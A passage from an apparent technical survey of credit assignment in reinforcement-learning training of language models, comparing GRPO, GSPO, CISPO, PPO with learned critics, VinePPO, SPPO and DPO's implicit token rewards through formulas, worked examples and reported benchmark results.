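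Suppose the first letter still decides the score, but $n$ irrelevant letters follow it, each with its own preference at even odds. Every response pushes the first preference by +0.25 and each of the others by +0.25 or −0.25 at random. Averaged over $N$ responses, the push on the first preference, which is the signal, is still 0.25, and the combined noise on the others has a typical size of $0.25\sqrt{n/N}$. With 1,000 irrelevant letters, it takes 1,000 responses to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

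Language models are less noisy than this because most of their choices are far from even. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent adds about 1/25 as much variance as an even choice. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the high variance that hampered REINFORCE with weakly initialized models matters less when training on human preferences, because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step.

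A control experiment in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much token-level noise a training run can tolerate. It multiplied each token's GRPO advantage by a random number between 0 and 1. Because these weights are unrelated to the outcome, they halve the expected update without changing its direction, and they add noise. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 51.1 across mathematics benchmarks with random weights and 51.3 with plain GRPO. For a model specialized in mathematics, the figures were 56.8 and 57.3.

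More informative weights did help. Li and colleagues replaced each token in turn with a blank, measured how much the model's prediction of its own final answer changed, and gave influential tokens more weight. This raised the first model's average to 53.7. However, the method measures how much a token affects the answer, not whether it helps, so an influential mistake in a correct response gets a larger positive weight. The responses were also at most 1,024 tokens long, so the result is limited evidence about solutions ten times that length.

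### Reusing samples: importance ratios and clipping

Writing long responses is slow, and extra hardware does little to speed up any one of them. Developers therefore usually split a large batch into parts and update the policy several times before sampling again. From the second update on, an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote the responses. GRPO corrects for this with the token-level importance ratio defined earlier, written $\rho_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of response $i$. A token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12 since sampling, for instance, has a ratio of 1.2. Each token then contributes the term

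$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big).$$

Leaving aside the KL penalty, GRPO maximizes the expected average of these terms, taken first over the tokens in each response and then over the responses in the group. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A limit is a constant and has no gradient, so a token on which the clipped term takes effect stops contributing to the update. The minimum makes clipping one-sided:

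| | Ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ | Ratio within the range | Ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient, weighted by the ratio | Gradient, weighted by the ratio | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Gradient, weighted by the ratio | Gradient, weighted by the ratio |

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20 percent, and a token in an incorrect response stops contributing once its probability has fallen by more than 20 percent. Tokens whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still contribute. Right after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

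The ratios also give tokens within a response unequal weights. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that in correct responses this works against the purpose of training, because tokens whose probability has already risen get larger weights than tokens whose probability has lagged. Later updates widen the gap until clipping stops it.

### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

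Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, designed GSPO because they considered GRPO's objective ill-posed. Importance sampling corrects a mismatch between two distributions by averaging over many weighted samples. GRPO, they argue, has only one sample from each next-token distribution, so its token ratios correct nothing and add noise, which accumulates over long responses and which clipping makes worse. They also hold that the unit of optimization "should match the unit of reward." Since the score belongs to the whole response, GSPO gives the whole response one ratio:

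$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}.$$

$s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO replaces GRPO's $\rho_{i,t}$ with $s_i$, so clipping keeps or drops the whole response, and every token in it has equal weight. For the earlier 1,000-token response with a full ratio of about 21,000, $s_i$ is only 1.01. Zheng and colleagues therefore set much tighter clipping limits, 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. With these limits, a correct response of 1,000 tokens is clipped once its total probability has risen by about half, while one of 10,000 tokens can become about 55 times as probable before it is clipped.

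The argument from single samples is weaker than it looks, because GSPO also uses only one sample of each response, and both methods average over the batch. As explained earlier, a token ratio corrects for the choice of its own token but not for what comes before and after it. GSPO's ratio doesn't supply the missing correction either, since it can be 1.01 when the full sequence ratio is 21,000. Length normalization gives up the exact correction to reduce variance.

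The main evidence for GSPO is therefore its training results. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, taking four updates from each batch, and tested it on competition mathematics and programming. GSPO trained stably throughout and achieved higher training accuracy and benchmark scores than GRPO with the same computing power and number of prompts. The model is a mixture of experts, which activates only some blocks of its parameters for each token. After a single update, about 10 percent of the blocks activated for the same response were different, which made token ratios change sharply. GRPO, unlike GSPO, needed a workaround called Routing Replay, which reuses the original blocks when computing the ratios. The Qwen team later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

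GSPO learned faster than GRPO even though it clipped about 100 times the share of tokens, and changing the clipping limits did not close this gap in clipping. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and use samples inefficiently. But the two methods differ in the importance ratio, the clipping unit and the clipping limits, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences helped.

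Clipping whole responses also has drawbacks. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that once the average ratio leaves the range, GSPO discards every token, including those whose probabilities have barely changed. Large shifts in the middle of a response can also average out, so the response stays in the range and the tokens after the shift still enter the update. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, add that when the upper limit is wider than the lower one, GSPO drops more wrong responses than right ones. Right responses then dominate the update, which upsets the balance between successes and failures that cancels out the updates to irrelevant tokens on fresh samples.

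### Token ratios as an approximation

Later in 2025, the Qwen team published a more favorable account of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, start from the exact response-level objective, whose weight is the product of the token ratios. Write each ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. If the changes are small,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t,$$

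and differentiating the right-hand side gives the gradient of the token-level objective. On this view, the token objective is a first-order approximation to the response objective, and the mismatch between units does no harm while the two policies are close.

The approximation is accurate only when the per-token changes in probability add up to a small total, so longer sequences require smaller changes per token. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.01 percent more probable, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. At 1 percent per token, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11.

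Even with fresh samples, a gap remains because developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Zheng, Lin and colleagues deliberately enlarged this difference by generating at 8-bit precision and training at 16-bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 mathematics problems, in runs totaling hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. On fresh samples, plain REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and token ratios was the most stable method and scored best. Without the ratios, training soon collapsed. With two or four updates per batch, the method also needed both clipping and Routing Replay to avoid an early collapse.

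These runs clipped token by token, so stable training does not require GSPO's ratio. None of them used GSPO, so they don't show which method is better. Whenever they reused samples, they also relied on Routing Replay, which GSPO had made unnecessary.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, question whether the ratio matters much at all. They derive REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline without assuming anything about which policy wrote the responses. Their starting point is a high expected score with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ for leaving the current policy $\pi_k$. For the policy that best meets this goal, the quantity

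$$r(x,y) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}$$

is the same for every response. If training penalizes the squared difference in this quantity between each pair of responses, one gradient step from $\pi_k$ gives the update with weights $r_i - \bar r$, up to a constant.

The derivation justifies a single step, but repeated steps can still end at a poor policy unless something limits them, as Yao and colleagues show in an example with three possible actions and badly distributed data. They conclude that clipping matters far more in GRPO than the importance ratio, and that developers can often make the clipping range much wider than usual. This fits the Qwen team's finding that clipping is essential when samples are reused. It fits less well with the team's finding that training collapsed when they removed the ratios, but in that experiment the ratios were correcting a numerical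 mismatch that the team had deliberately enlarged.

### The words that clipping removes

Clipping restricts increases in probability more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. Suppose the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach that limit, because its probability can only rise to 1, a ratio of about 1.18. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at just 0.012.

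*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the company MiniMax ran into this effect while developing a reasoning model. In early experiments, GRPO failed to produce long chains of reasoning, and ablation tests suggested that clipping was the main cause. The affected words included "However," "Recheck," "Wait" and "Aha," which often mark the point where a solution backtracks or changes approach. These words were rare in the base model's output, so their ratios tended to be high after the first update, and clipping then excluded them from the rest of the 16 rounds of updates that MiniMax made on each batch. Raising the upper clipping limit helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

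Clipping also interferes with the cancellation described above. Without clipping, token ratios preserve it, because they reweight the old policy's choices at a position to match the current policy's. But when clipping removes the gradient for "Wait" in right responses, the alternatives at the same position keep their positive weights, and raising them pulls "Wait" back toward its old probability within the batch. Each new batch resets the ratios to 1, so clipping slows a rare word's rise without preventing it. If a word's probability rises 20 percent in every batch, it takes about 21 batches to go from 1 percent to 50 percent.

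MiniMax's remedy, CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization), limits the weight and keeps the gradient. In the form MiniMax used, the update is

$$g_{\text{CISPO}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\,\hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

A token whose ratio is above the limit still contributes, with the limit as its weight. Lambert describes this as trading some bias for lower variance. *MiniMax-M1* reports that, on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition in half as many training steps. DAPO is a GRPO variant with a higher upper limit. SAPO, which Wang and colleagues describe, is a compromise in which a token's weight is greatest at a ratio of 1 and shrinks smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1.

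Whether training needs ordinary clipping depends on how much it updates the policy on each batch. In the preference training that Ahmadian and colleagues studied, clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference because the policy changed little between updates. Zheng, Lin and colleagues saw runs collapse without clipping when they reused samples, and they cite this as a reason to expect instability from CISPO. Their unclipped runs capped the importance weights, as CISPO does, but they used a cap of 5 and a mixture-of-experts model, so the result is a reason for caution about CISPO but not a direct test of it.

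## PPO: a value estimate at every token

PPO uses the same clipped objective as GRPO but gives each token its own advantage. To estimate these advantages, it trains a critic to predict the final score from the prompt and the response so far. Changes in the prediction suggest whether the latest tokens helped or hurt. A setting called λ controls how much the policy's updates rely on these changes.

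### Training the critic

The critic usually starts as a copy of the initial policy, or of the reward model if there is one, with an output layer that produces a single number. The policy writes a batch of responses, the checker or reward model scores them, and training adjusts the critic's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the squared error

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\Big].$$

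$G_t$ is the return defined earlier, which equals the final score if there is no other reward. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so if a fifth of the continuations from an unfinished text succeed, the best prediction for that text is 0.2.

After the first few dozen tokens, however, nearly every unfinished response is unique, so the critic is trained on only one outcome for it. If a solution contains an error but still reaches a correct answer, the unfinished response gets the label 1 both before and after the error. To learn that the error was harmful, the critic has to generalize from similar errors in other responses. The value it must estimate also shifts during training, because the policy's chance of recovering from an error changes.

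### From predictions to advantages

For each token, the training program computes the temporal-difference error, which is the reward at that token plus the change in the critic's prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

The value after the last token is zero. If the critic is perfect, $\delta_t$ is the token's true credit as defined earlier. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds the errors at later tokens, with weights that shrink with distance:

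$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The general formula also has a discount factor, which is 1 here. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is its own $\delta_t$. At $\lambda = 1$, the predictions for later positions cancel, leaving $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$, the return minus the prediction made just before the token.

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analyzed this trade-off for simulated robots learning to walk. At $\lambda = 1$, the average update is correct however inaccurate the critic is, because the prediction serves only as a baseline. But the update is noisy, since the final score also reflects every later choice. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the noise and introduces bias only if the critic is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious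 problem because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data, whereas noise averages out with more samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 0.95 as a common starting value for $\lambda$.

### The corrected error again

Suppose a response has four steps, each treated as one action, and earns a score of 1. The critic's predictions before the steps are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, and they are accurate.

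| Step | Prediction before | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | REINFORCE, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an error | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.41 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Continues from the error | 0.2 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Corrects the error | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.79 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Gives the right answer | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.30 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

At λ = 0, training weakens the error and reinforces the correction. At λ = 1, it reinforces the error as much as REINFORCE does, and gives the step that continued from the error the same weight as the correction. In this example, the error's advantage is positive for any λ above about 0.66.

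At λ = 1, if scores are 0 or 1 and the critic's predictions lie between them, a token's advantage is never negative in a correct response and never positive in an incorrect one. The score therefore determines the sign of the advantage, and the critic affects only its size. This ignores the KL penalty and any rescaling of advantages across the batch.

Across many samples, training with λ = 1 still makes the error less likely, as a single score did in the earlier example about primes. The error's average weight here is −0.3, because only a fifth of the responses that make it succeed. With λ = 1, the critic therefore acts as a more accurate baseline, which reduces noise but does not divide credit correctly within any one response.

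λ = 0 does divide the credit, but only as well as the critic predicts. Suppose the critic misses the error and predicts 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The error then gets an advantage of 0 in every response, whether the response succeeds or fails, and no amount of data will teach the policy to avoid it. At λ = 1 the average for the error would still be −0.3, because only the prediction before the error enters the calculation.

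In real responses, many tokens separate an error from its correction, so λ must be closer to 1 for the correction to count. As *VAPO* (2025) points out, $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, so with λ = 0.95 a correction 100 tokens later has almost no effect on the error's advantage. That advantage stays negative, provided the critic's value estimate fell at the error. With λ = 0.99, the correction still has a weight of 0.37 at 100 tokens but less than 0.0001 at 1,000. A value of λ that acts like 1 in a short answer can therefore act much more like 0 in a long solution.

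On short responses, developers have often found that λ works best at or near 1. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) searched values from 0.95 to 1 on mathematics problems and chose 1, and Ahmadian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for preference training. With λ this high, PPO does little token-level credit assignment. Lowering λ does not fix this by itself. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), by Manvi, Hong and colleagues, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0 hurt a policy with an ordinary critic but helped one with a more accurate critic.

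### Why critics are hard to train on long responses

For a 10,000-token solution, the critic must make 10,000 predictions but has only one outcome to learn from. Two common practices make this harder, according to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance study of long chains of reasoning.

Many developers start the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model is trained to score only finished responses, and it tends to score unfinished text lower the less complete the text is. A critic with this bias predicts a higher score as the text grows, so $\delta_t$ is positive even at tokens that contributed nothing. GAE adds up these errors, so the earliest tokens get the most inflated advantages. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias for the sharp drop in response length and accuracy they saw at the start of ordinary PPO training.

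The other practice is to train the critic with λ below 1. Many implementations train it toward $\hat A_t + V_\phi(s_t)$ instead of $G_t$. At λ = 0.95, the final score has almost no direct influence on the target 100 tokens earlier. That target consists mostly of the critic's own later predictions, so early in training the critic is fitted to its own errors.

Yuan and colleagues changed both practices. They trained the critic on responses from a frozen policy before reinforcement learning began, and they used λ = 1 for the critic while keeping a lower value for the policy. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with Qwen2.5-32B and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 percent, GRPO 35.8 percent and the repaired PPO 41.9 percent. They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

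| λ for the policy | AIME score (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

The drop at λ = 1 suggests that the repaired critic was useful as more than a baseline. Kazemnejad and colleagues preferred λ = 1, but their responses had at most 1,024 tokens, so later choices added less noise to the final score. Yuan and colleagues found that the repaired PPO clearly beat GRPO only in mathematics, which made up most of their training data. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, PPO scored 48.8 percent on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9 percent, but the two were within a point of each other on science questions and programming problems.

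*VAPO*, also from ByteDance, adapts the policy's λ to the length $T$ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

The weights in GAE then add up to about $\alpha T$, so a token's advantage depends on later changes across a fixed fraction of the response. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, λ would be 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. With this change and the repaired critic, *VAPO* reports 60.4 percent on the 2024 AIME with Qwen2.5-32B, more than 10 points above DAPO, which has no critic. VAPO also adds a loss that directly imitates correct responses, so the critic may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result shows that PPO with a critic can work well on long solutions.

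### VinePPO: sampling in place of a critic

To avoid the critic's errors, Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with repeated sampling, the procedure described earlier for measuring the value of unfinished text. Their method, VinePPO, samples nine continuations at each boundary between reasoning steps to estimate the value at that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The policy does not train on the continuations.

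In one example, the task is to find $g(4)$ given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$. One step of the model's solution is to find $f(x)$ when $x = 4$, but the correct step is to find the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step gets an advantage of −0.6, and all the others get zero.

Individual estimates can be far off, because nine continuations give a standard error of up to 0.17 for one value and 0.24 for the difference between two. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions get −0.3 and +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful. Sampling noise alone could produce such a pair. Unlike a critic's bias, these errors average out over many responses.

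To measure how accurate ordinary critics are, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated true values from 256 continuations at each step. The tests used DeepSeekMath 7B, a small mathematics model, on MATH, a set of competition problems:

- The share of PPO's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to about 65 percent during training. VinePPO's estimates stayed between 70 and 90 percent.
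- Given five possible next steps from the same text, the critic picked the best one at close to the chance rate of 20 percent for most of the training. VinePPO did so with high accuracy throughout.
- The critic's error grew toward the end of a solution, while VinePPO's fell. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorizes the openings of solutions, which resemble its training data, and generalizes poorly to the more varied text that follows.

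These critics' predictions explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in value, so they looked well trained by this common measure. But a critic can achieve this by recognizing which problems are hard and which solutions have clearly failed. Token-level credit requires comparing two possible next steps in the same solution, which such a critic may be unable to do.

With the same number of training responses, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K, for both the 7-billion-parameter model and a 1.1-billion-parameter one. The gap was larger on MATH, the harder set. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy at a given training accuracy, which suggests that it learned more from each problem and memorized less. Nine continuations worked better than three or one.

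VinePPO changed both the value estimates and the way advantages are computed from them. PPO ran at λ = 1, while VinePPO's differences between neighboring values correspond to λ = 0 applied to whole steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain over PPO to better value estimates, on the grounds that they changed nothing else. Because both changed, the experiment shows that accurate values and a low λ work well together, but it cannot separate their effects.

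The extra sampling lengthened each training step from 312 to 583 seconds for the larger model and from 80 to 380 seconds for the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. It also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer use.

Long solutions would require much more sampling. A ten-step solution needs nine continuations from each of about ten points, and these average half a solution in length, so they add roughly 45 solutions' worth of text. For a 10,000-token solution with 100 steps, the continuations would total 4.5 million tokens. At 30,000 tokens per second, the top speed in these experiments on eight H100 processors, generating them for one batch of 512 responses would take about 21 hours. Sampling from fewer points would take less time but make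 the credit coarser.

### SPPO: a critic for the prompt alone

The opposite answer to bad token values is to stop estimating them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO* (sequence-level PPO), argue that GRPO works because it treats the whole response as one action and so avoids the noise in token-level estimates. GRPO pays for this by sampling several responses to every prompt to get a baseline. SPPO keeps a critic but shows it only the prompt. The critic predicts the policy's chance of solving the problem, and every token in the response gets the advantage

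$$\hat A = r(x,y) - V_\phi(x).$$

SPPO needs only one response per prompt. It still computes and clips importance ratios at each token, so it amounts to REINFORCE with PPO's clipping and a learned baseline for each prompt.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue against token-level critics by plotting a critic's predictions over the course of correct and incorrect solutions. The predictions typically separate only in the last few tokens, which they call the tail effect. They conclude that credit then depends more on a token's position than on its contribution. However, the plots do not include true values, and a solution that eventually fails may have had a good chance of succeeding until near the end. Manvi and colleagues did estimate true values on long solutions and found that an ordinary critic's error was largest in the middle third, which supports Wang, Li and colleagues' doubts about token-level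 critics.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained two small reasoning models on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
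| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO, 1.5-billion-parameter critic | – | 58.56 |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is at most about one point, which is weak evidence when two of the benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each. The claim that SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast is stronger, but some of that advantage comes from the batch settings. For the larger model, both methods used 512 prompts per update, so GRPO generated 4,096 responses per update and SPPO only 512. GRPO with 64 prompts per update would have been a closer comparison.

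The prompt critic did not have to be very accurate. On 200 prompts, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the policy's success rate over 64 attempts. It predicted about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved and 0.8 for those it almost always solved. Each failure on a problem the policy almost never solves therefore gets a weight of about −0.5, when an accurate baseline would make it close to zero. These weights cancel on average but add noise. The smaller critic did slightly better than the full-sized one and reduced memory use by 12.8 percent.

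The comparison between SPPO and PPO is less informative than it looks because the PPO baseline lacked the settings that had made PPO competitive on long responses. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results partly to the bias that GAE accumulates over thousands of tokens, but they ran PPO at λ = 1, where an inaccurate critic does not bias the average update on fresh samples. Noise or the training setup is a more likely cause. Their scripts trained the critic for 50 steps before the policy began to learn. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, PPO scored 20.6 percent on AIME with 50 steps of initial critic training and 30.1 percent with 100, and λ = 1 was the worst setting tested for the policy.

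### Are token values worth estimating?

VinePPO and SPPO both improve on PPO by removing its token-level critic, which fits the evidence that an ordinary critic contributes little to credit assignment. The two papers explain this differently. In the SPPO paper, Wang, Li and colleagues blame the division of a response into token-level actions. VinePPO's results count against that explanation, because the method keeps separate values for unfinished responses, computes them more accurately, and beats both PPO and the methods with one advantage per response. Yuan and colleagues' repaired critic is further evidence against it, from responses as long as SPPO's.

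SPPO shows how much a training run can achieve with only a rough estimate of a problem's difficulty. That makes VinePPO's sampling harder to justify on long solutions, where it would need to improve greatly on uniform credit to be worth the compute. VinePPO outperformed GRPO and RLOO in experiments with solutions of at most 1,024 tokens. SPPO's experiments used solutions up to eight times as long but included no accurate token values, so they don't show how much accuracy SPPO loses by ignoring differences within a response.

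## DPO: token rewards implied by preferences between whole responses

DPO trains on pairs of responses that a person or a reward model has already compared, and its loss uses only the probabilities of whole responses. Because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, a DPO-trained policy also defines a reward for every token, which some researchers interpret as that token's credit.

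### From the best policy to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss in the bandit framing. They started from the KL-penalized objective $J$ given earlier. The policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

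To check this, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective for one prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does better.

The formula is no use for computing $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around this by solving for the reward:

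$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

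This is the loss for training an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward $\hat r$ in place of the output layer's score.

### The same loss, token by token

The implicit reward is a sum of one log-ratio per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues gave a reason to treat each log-ratio as its token's reward in *From r to Q*. They rederived the loss in the token-level MDP, allowing every token to have its own reward $r(s_t, y_t)$.

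Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest value that any policy can reach from the unfinished text $s$, counting future rewards minus future KL penalties. Let $Q^*$ be the corresponding value of writing a particular token next:

$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

These differ from the earlier $V$ and $Q$, which described the current policy and left out the penalty. The best policy and its value are then

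$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t,y_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{y'} e^{Q^*(s_t,y')/\beta}.$$

A language model computes its probabilities in the same way. It produces a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total. The logits of any language model, multiplied by $\beta$, therefore act as $Q^*$ for some token-level reward, whether or not the model was trained with DPO. Training has to make that reward agree with people's preferences.

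Combining the equations for $Q^*$ and $\pi^*$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(x)$. Both responses to a prompt have the same $V^*(x)$, so it cancels in the comparison, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did before, and the DPO loss is the same.

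If the only reward comes at the end, then under the equation every earlier token's log-ratio reward equals the change in $V^*$ that the token causes, which closely resembles the true credit defined earlier. In the two-letter example, where only the first letter matters, take $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that chooses A and B with equal probability. The best policy writes A first 73 percent of the time. A first A gets a reward of $\log(0.73/0.5) = +0.38$, a first B gets −0.62, and the second letter gets zero. A policy that solved the DPO problem exactly would therefore assign credit sensibly. Reinforced Token Optimization, which a later section covers, relies on this idea when it uses DPO's token rewards in PPO.

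### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

The proof also reveals a limit. Take any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, called a potential, and set it to zero for finished responses. Then add its change to every token's reward:

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

This is potential-based shaping. The added terms sum to $-\Phi(x)$ over a whole response, which is the same for every response to the prompt, so they change neither the preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues credit the result about the best policy to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

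Suppose a three-token response has token rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With potentials of 0 at the start, 0.5 after the first token and 0.9 after the second, the shaped rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The total is still 1, but nine tenths of the credit has moved from the last token to the first two.

In text generation, any change to the token rewards that preserves every response's total is a case of shaping. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response, so the running total of the changes depends only on that partial response and can serve as $\Phi$. Comparisons of whole responses therefore cannot show which token rewards the judges had in mind.

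DPO's log-ratios are one choice among these, fixed by the requirement that next-token probabilities add up to 1. If the policy had the right total for every possible response, those totals would determine its log-ratios. But a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and many policies fit the same preference pairs with different token rewards. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, call the resulting token credit "weakly identified." Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that how close the learned advantages come to the true ones depends on the training data.

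### What one pair teaches

The DPO update moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[w\,(h_c - h_r)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big).$$

Here $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Each is a sum of one term per token, so every token of the chosen response gets the weight $\beta w$, and every token of the rejected response gets $-\beta w$. At the start of training, both responses have an implicit reward of zero, so $w$ is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, and rises toward 1 as the rejected response's reward exceeds the chosen one's by more. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without $w$ could make the model's output degenerate.

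If the two responses open with the same words, those tokens have the same gradient in both, and the opposite weights cancel exactly. For example, the chosen answer to "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" might be "It is Mercury, of course" and the rejected answer "It is Venus, of course." The table uses made-up probabilities to show the result of some training.

| Part of the answer | Probability before and after, chosen | Log-ratio | Probability before and after, rejected | Log-ratio |
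|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is" | 0.50, 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.50, 0.45 | −0.11 |
| "Mercury" or "Venus" | 0.60, 0.80 | +0.29 | 0.30, 0.10 | −1.10 |
| "of course" | 0.20, 0.21 | +0.05 | 0.20, 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Whole answer | | +0.23 | | −1.26 |

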